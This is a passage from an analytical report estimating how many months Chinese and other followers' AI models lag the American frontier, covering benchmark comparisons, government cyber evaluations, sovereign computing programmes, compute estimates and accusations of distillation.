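Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is higher for Chinese models than for open-weight models. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but the seven-month average includes a period when China was weaker. According to *How far behind are open models*, Chinese open models were notably further behind than open models as a whole before Meta's Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. Since then it has made little difference whether one counts all open models or only Chinese ones. The December 2025 comparison nevertheless suggests that seven months was still about right two years later.

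European models have been further back. The French company Mistral's Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, when the frontier was at 146.8. The conversion gives a lag of nine and a half months, though Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same score six and a half months earlier. DeepSeek's R1 had scored more than four points higher in January. But Mistral Medium 3 is an old, mid-sized model, and newer ones such as Mistral Large 4 may be closer to the frontier or further from it. scaling01 leaves Europe out of the comparison, arguing that it has the money and talent but has not shown serious interest in competing. The US government's comparisons include only American and Chinese models, so they don't show how other national programmes compare either.

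American companies also publish open-weight models that are well behind their own best. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 139.6, about eight months behind GPT-5, which came out two days later and scored 150. The Chinese company Alibaba had published a model that scored 145.3 less than two weeks before gpt-oss-120b came out.

These lags apply to people with enough hardware to run the largest models, such as Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. Someone limited to a consumer card may therefore be several months further behind than someone who can rent a server.

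### Tests that developers choose or train for

A developer can make its model look closer to the frontier by reporting the tests on which the model does well, or by training it on similar questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but only about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own benchmarks.

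CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. It also uses item response theory, but in a simpler form in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its capability and the task's difficulty. CAISI weights each field equally. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

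In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. The table below combines scores from the two evaluations, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 97 | 99 |
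| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing known faults in public software | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | (none) |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |

The followers nearly match GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, where all three models score so close to the maximum that the tests can show little difference. They are far behind on PortBench and the abstract puzzles. Results on the two software tests differ widely, although both measure the same skill. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, so that test doesn't explain the lag's reduction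 from eight months to six. Some of the reduction may come from the change in tests, because the July evaluation had no abstract puzzles.

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, which is a reason to look for other evidence. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It sets a series of thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model doing so. The roughly 110 gaps suggest that open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

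The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private FrontierMath problems, which could have helped closed models pass thresholds early. Neither problem explains the gap on PortBench, since CAISI wrote that test and ran the Chinese models on its own servers. The post suggests, speculatively, that the gap on real work is even larger, because companies with many business customers learn from a wider variety of tasks.

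The shortest lags come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to estimate a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. For Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score. Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 were more favorable still. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company reported, but none of the 35 tested cyber, biological or chemical skills, and few tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

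scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability. If that is right, both lags can be correct. A company worried about losing customers to free models should look at the shorter one, because customers mostly pay for everyday usefulness. The longer one is a better guide to when a follower could do something that only the leader can do now.

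The size of the gap in coding is less clear. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies are closest to the American ones in agentic coding, and scaling01 finds Kimi K3 comparable to the frontier there, yet CAISI's private coding test, PortBench, produced one of the widest gaps. Kimi K3 is newer than the models CAISI tested, so it may have caught up, or the public coding tests may overstate its ability, as they did with GLM-5.2. The lag in visual and spatial reasoning is more typical. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that open-weight models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

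### The lag in cyber capability

The lag in dangerous skills matters more than the average lag for the argument that restraint is pointless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag in hacking as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

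One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from those suitable for a technical novice to those for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

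The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. In "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore longer than AISI's headline range implies. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

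AISI warned that the narrower gap might not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and followers had yet to match them. Kimi K3 did not match them in July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did.

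Then in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, it did not lag. But in October Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. This estimate, the most recent, suggests that the narrowing AISI saw in early summer has stopped or reversed, though some of the apparent change may only reflect differences between the tests.

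A follower's model can be months behind the frontier and still be capable enough to do harm. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, although the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

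### Models that the leaders hold back

All these lags are measured from the day a company announces or releases a model, but the company has the model earlier. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch's seven-month average. It's plausible that the real lag is longer than the measured one, but outsiders can't check how long either side waits before release.

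Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of date matters. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. Anthropic launched it on 7 April through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score, followed on 9 June. This level of capability therefore has three possible starting dates across three and a half months. The earliest is the right one for a race between companies to build more powerful AI, because a company can use a model in its own research before releasing it. For customers, the right date is when they can buy it.

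Mythos Preview affects the forward-looking gap but not Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, which is measured against the older models that Kimi K3 matches. Kimi K3 came out more than three months after Mythos Preview and still scored about 5.5 ECI points lower. At Moonshot's recent pace of 13.8 points a year, closing that difference would take about another five months. scaling01 therefore estimates a forward-looking gap of 8.6 months on Moonshot's trend, 8.8 on Z.ai's and 11 on the trend for China as a whole. Counting from February instead of April would add about six weeks to each estimate.

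The estimates about the future are less reliable than those about the past. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's version of the index. The trends are also based on few releases. The forecasts assume that Chinese companies will keep improving at their recent pace, which depends partly on what they can learn from the American models ahead of them.

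## Inventories of state-backed computing and model programmes

Researchers count government-funded computers and model projects to judge which other countries might one day train a model near the frontier. Benchmarks aren't enough for this because they can only measure models that already exist.

### The Sovereign AI Index

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, keeps an inventory of state-backed computing and model projects in every country except the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if there is evidence of three things. First, the government must have signed a law, contract or similar document and contributed resources such as money, land or computing time. Second, it must have said that it wants domestic AI capacity for reasons of security, economic strength or culture. Third, the public contribution must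 be at least $2 million for computing, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, CNAS judges the project's size from its hardware or model. The computers must be in the country or its region, but a foreign company may run them. The index excludes contracts that only buy off-the-shelf AI.

With thresholds this low, projects of very different sizes count equally. The entries include a €25 million French machine with 112 AMD chips, a University of Cape Town computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million, and a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with a budget of $3.54 billion.

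CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, lists 185 projects, of which 59% are infrastructure, 32% models and 9% data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, but growth may no longer be accelerating. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 41 new projects of all kinds in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous half-year. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62% to 80%, so the number of new infrastructure projects held steady at a little over 30 in each period, while new model and data projects fell by more than half.

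The projects are spread over 67 countries, but 40% of those countries have only one. Funding is much more concentrated, with the top ten countries accounting for about 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. CNAS's totals include everything from announced roadmaps to money already paid out, and its sources often don't show which is which, so the totals don't measure actual spending. CNAS labels each project as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, but "operational" means only that some of the service is available. A project can therefore be labelled operational while most of its chips are still on order.

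### Shares of the world's AI computing

The index can't be used to compare these projects with American and Chinese capacity. CSET says the United States "controls" 75% of the world's AI computing and China 15%. These percentages match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describe where large machines were located in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset behind the paper's figures covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and has since retired the dataset. The figures also don't establish who controls the machines, since a company in one country can own or rent machines in another.

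Newer estimates use other methods. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates shares from customs records and China's own chip production, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them.

| What the estimate covers | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where large AI computers stood | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
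| Where AI chips ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Who owned AI chips | end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |

The 71% covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so the full American share of ownership is higher. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling explains much of the difference from the customs figure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Google has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to roughly 8%.

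By the customs estimate, 18% of AI computing has gone to the rest of the world, and some of that belongs to American companies with data centres abroad. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI computing by May 2025. The shift happened because private technology companies, most of them American, started building much larger machines than governments do. None of these shares measures what states own, even for China, because Epoch AI's Chinese category covers all companies based there.

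### What the national programmes have delivered

**China.** CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China soon doing without American technology. China has working alternatives, but they are small by American standards. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has Huawei chips equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s, at a cost of $6.4 billion, and should reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. It now has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

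Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. UBS forecasts that domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors by 2028, which is consistent with these estimates because they could have most of a market that is short of chips. Beijing is also protecting that market. According to Tom's Hardware, it has told technology companies to use their Nvidia hardware only in operations abroad.

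China's best models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and it's uncertain how much the domestic stack contributed to those models. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by Tech Buzz China, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei did not say for which stage. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words, needs far more computing than the later ones, so Huawei's part in V4 could have been large or small.

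**The European Union** has some computing capacity running and much more planned. Its joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, reports in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) that its JUPITER machine is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and that a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, will arrive in 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* mentions 19 existing "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres that help companies and researchers use AI, but CNAS lists at least one of these, Spain's 1HealthAI, as still in development.

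In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. The EU and member states would each provide half the public money. The EU's €5 billion would cover up to €500 million for each of four medium-sized sites and up to €1 billion for each of three large ones. Only the first phase, worth €1 billion, is firm. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet, reports that the other €4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that politicians haven't agreed.

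*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) reports that the public money covers only the chips and that the Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion. Industry experts told Fakti.bg's source that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.

If built in full, the sites will greatly increase Europe's AI computing capacity. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the requirements in units, each equal to the number of top-end chips in Europe's strongest AI factory. A medium-sized site must start with at least one unit and later have three, and a large site must start with about two and later have at least four. All seven sites together would have about 24 units. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that the hardware remains American, and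 the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but the Commission moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bidders for medium-sized sites have until 4 February 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Winners may take up to 18 months after signing contracts to start operating, so a site contracted in mid-2027 might not open until the end of 2028.

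**South Korea.** A group of companies and universities led by SK Telecom built A.X K1 from scratch with government grants, though SK Telecom bought the chips itself. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The main training run took 73 days and used 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Anyone may download the weights and use them commercially. The project's stated purpose is to reduce reliance on foreign closed models and help South Korea become one of the top three AI powers.

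**India.** India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Chatham House puts the government's AI strategy at $1.25 billion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 1,700 Indian AI firms have raised over $5.5 billion in total since the government launched its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. They raised an average of about $3 million each, far too little to train a frontier model. In the first half of 2026, India added four computing programmes, including one of the country's largest clusters, and showed two state-backed models, Sarvam and Param2, at its AI summit in February. The country's chips come from Nvidia and AMD, and much of its cloud computing comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

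**The Gulf states.** Abu Dhabi's government cloud is already operating, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Oracle runs it on infrastructure from G42's Core42. Each Blackwell chip has somewhat more computing power than two H100s, so the cloud's $3.54 billion budget comes to several hundred thousand dollars per H100-equivalent, compared with about $79,000 at Huawei's site. The budget presumably covers much besides chips, and the difference shows how poorly spending predicts computing power. The UAE also trained a family of open models, Falcon, from scratch. The latest Falcon model in a table published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, used about 256 H100s on Amazon's cloud. The UAE hasn't disclosed what the family cost, but Lawfare thinks the sum is probably significant. Stargate UAE, a far larger data centre project, depends on Nvidia and OpenAI.

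Japan ranks near the top of the spending table but had only a marginal share of AI computing in 2025. Some of the money may not have been turned into machines yet. Japan's projects include a cloud programme of the economy ministry. Chatham House describes the country's approach to energy for data centres as cautious, with an emphasis on getting more out of existing infrastructure.

CNAS finds that the UK is one of a handful of places, along with India, South Korea and Taiwan, with programmes operating in computing, models and data. But the UK doesn't own a frontier developer. DeepMind was founded there, but Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million. Chatham House thinks a single British-founded frontier company could transform the country's prospects, which suggests the existing programmes won't do so alone.

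### How far 10,000 chips would go

To estimate what a national cluster could train, suppose a government devotes 10,000 H100-class chips to one model for 90 days. A cluster of that size would roughly match Abu Dhabi's cloud and provide less than 0.1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world total has passed 15 million H100-equivalents.

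An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 16 times as many. The cluster would need four years to perform that many operations. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed models of 2026, so the gap to today's frontier could be larger.

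The example favours the government by assuming that no one else needs the chips, that the chips rarely break down and that the developers get the model right without using computing for trial runs. Europe's gigafactories would have to split their capacity equally between training models and running them. With that split, 10,000 chips would provide only 1/32 of Grok 4's total computing.

A.X K1, a model from a national project, has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1/250 of the estimate for Grok 4. On the assumptions above, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could do all of Grok 4's training in six months, though it would take longer if Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

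On this calculation, most countries in the index are unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch on the machines they have now. The number of operations is only a rough guide to a model's quality, because better methods and data get more out of each operation, and a developer that learns from stronger models may need fewer. A country's total capacity is an even worse guide, because most of it is used for other things. Epoch AI thinks that even worldwide, most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

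### Rivals, publishers and buyers

A national programme could affect frontier developers by competing with them, publishing models that others can use, or buying from them. These activities have different effects on safety commitments, and many programmes do more than one.

Only China now has developers close enough to the frontier to shorten a leader's lead. South Korea wants to join it, and more governments are trying to train their own models. CNAS counts 21 projects training models from scratch below the frontier, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. It finds that all the from-scratch models are far behind the frontier and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. This could change if a government concentrated its money on one developer or rented computers abroad, but the CNAS index shows little sign of either so far.

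Several of the same programmes publish open weights, including those of South Korea, the UAE and Switzerland. A national model that is weaker than the Chinese ones anyone can download adds little risk. It probably also takes few customers from the leading developers, since its users tend to want something specific. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus model to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout, another free model.

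Most governments are mainly buyers of AI technology. More than three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were nearly absent before 2025 but now underlie projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan.

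National stacks can bring American companies money as well as take it away. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found Nvidia leading or supporting "AI factories" in 25 countries. It cites reports that Nvidia earns roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI also sell sovereignty packages. The paper concludes that these give customers more control over their data and where it is processed, but often change the form of their dependence on the seller rather than end it. For instance, Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, a promise they would not need to make if the US government had no power over their European clouds.

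The US government encourages such sales. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for exporting the full American stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which companies form consortia and compete for federal support to sell these bundles abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) gives the rationale that whoever builds the world's AI infrastructure can shape its standards and governance. China also exports its technology, through packages like Zhipu's and data centres in Malaysia, Uzbekistan and South Africa.

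A state's dependence on a foreign supplier gives the supplier leverage that could help a safety agreement. In the earlier example of three companies, the threat of losing chips kept a tempted member from leaving, and a supplier could apply the same threat to a state that stayed outside. The supplier could make new chips conditional on safety tests, or on protecting model weights from theft. The leverage is strongest where a foreign company runs the cloud and weakest over open weights a country has already downloaded. Leverage over chips a country already owns falls in between, since the chips keep working but need replacing as better ones appear.

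Using this leverage could also reduce it. American export controls caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and experiences like that give governments a reason to look for other suppliers. Between April and August 2026, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%, though some of those projects may have foreign suppliers whose names are private. CNAS wants Washington to make access to American technology more predictable, partly so that allies have less reason to build systems without it.

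A count of projects can't show what a government plans to use them for. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes sovereignty as a range of strategies with motives that include security, economic competitiveness and the survival of local languages. A cluster that runs a health service's software this year could train a military model the next. CNAS records each project's stated purpose, but that is unlikely to include any use the government wants to keep secret.

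An inventory also cannot measure pressure, which depends on how the leading companies react. A laboratory in San Francisco may ignore all 11 of India's projects but rush out a model because of one release from Moonshot, a private company whose programme would not appear in the index. If an executive cites the worldwide surge in sovereign AI as a reason not to slow down, it would be useful to ask which of the 185 projects the company expects to catch up with it.

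## Estimates of how much followers depend on the leaders

Chinese companies are the only foreign ones close enough to overtake a leading American company soon. Whether American companies can slow down without losing their lead therefore depends on what Chinese companies would do in that case. Benchmarks can't show this, because they measure the gap while the leaders were going at full speed.

### The lead as a limit on pacing

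Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make their models reliably do what they are supposed to do. But he thinks pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

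Amodei made an earlier version of this argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months. If Amodei is right about the limit, American companies can gain at most about seven months by slowing down, which is less than the year or two he wants.

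*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that his answer is to lengthen the lead through tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, an end to smuggling and remote access, and better protection of model weights. He believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. It isn't clear how long a lead would be enough, and when Qian asked people in Washington, nobody had a clear answer.

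Amodei's limit is correct if the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* instead compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. If that is accurate, the lead places no limit on pacing. The followers' speed probably depends partly on the leader's, so it matters how much of their progress comes from the leaders.

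### What followers get from leaders

ChinaTalk calls the followers' advantage "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. Distillation is the best-known kind, and CNAS (2026) notes that it lets a developer target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask the stronger model.

Distillation has become more attractive as companies have shifted towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The repeated attempts take a lot of computing, and a follower can copy some of the result without running all the failed ones. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful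 model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A large model already near the frontier has less to learn, so its gain would presumably be smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that the result also depends on how much computing the follower has for training.

Followers also benefit from knowing what works. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that a similar result is possible and worth the effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Several companies built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1. Leaders can also determine what followers work on. *The Imitation Trap*, published by AI Under Heaven,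 cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

Leading companies pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk says that suppliers often sell the same materials more widely some months later, at much lower prices. A company that waits can spend the savings on something else.

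Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but few seem to be moving from the United States to China. Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Theft could have a much larger and more sudden effect. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) warns that the American lead is illusory if China can take much of it overnight by stealing weights or research secrets.

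All these benefits shrink if the leader produces less that is new, but a slowdown in American research would not take away the followers' American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. If American companies bought fewer chips during a slowdown, there might be more for Chinese companies to buy or rent.

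Leaders learn from followers too. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, including DeepSeek's techniques for running models more efficiently, and American companies can use them. According to ChinaTalk, far more innovations have come from the American side.

### Accusations of distillation

The most detailed public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which counted exchanges with Claude that it attributed to Chinese developers:

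| Disclosure | Accused company | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The February exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that the June accusation involved another 25,000. According to 80,000 Hours, the 151 million exchanges took place over three months. Hindustan Times reports a total of more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. OpenAI made its own accusation in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

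These accusations come from interested parties. Anthropic loses business to cheaper copies, and it wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. It also decides which exchanges count as distillation, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the February exchanges as ones Anthropic had judged to be distillation attempts, and noted that the companies alleged a violation of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

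Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticises the American response. It describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum, which they had helped to found for safety research, to share information about distillation and so curb Chinese competitors. That is a fair point about the companies' motives, but it doesn't contradict their figures. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think that training on American models is unethical, because American companies built those models from internet data they had obtained for free.

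There is some evidence from China that distillation happens. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to truly surpass the leaders. Such a ban would make little sense if nobody distilled. Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence because they could have learned it from the many chatbot conversations on the internet.

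Smaller companies may have more reason to distil. The newsletter Interconnected pointed out that the three companies named in February were all independent laboratories that struggled to get good data, unlike the big technology companies. But this explanation looks less complete now that Anthropic has accused Alibaba, one of the biggest, of far more copying than those three combined.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

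The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate from computing power how many months of progress Chinese companies gain from distillation, which can't be determined from the number of exchanges alone. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate starts from the finding that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then uses DeepSeek's R1 distillation experiments and other evidence to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what benchmarks show.

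A 16-fold increase is four doublings, so if each doubling accounts for an equal share of the 13 months, each is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold increase. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The estimate depends heavily on the 16. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing at 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, and at about 3.5 to 1 for one leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. At 3.25 months per doubling, these ratios give:

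| American computing advantage | Lead expected from computing alone | Left to explain, if the real lead is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 5.9 months | nothing |

It's unclear which ratio is best. Individual companies train models, rather than whole countries, which favours the last row, but a company in a rich domestic industry can also learn from the other companies in it. The ratios may also count different chips. The 3.25 months comes from the institute's own comparison and might not fit the others.

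Even with the 16, anything that helps followers do more with less computing could explain the missing six months, including distillation, published research, cheap training materials and the Chinese companies' own inventions. ChinaTalk doubts that those inventions explain much. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less computing to find better methods faster, since those with more can run more experiments. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

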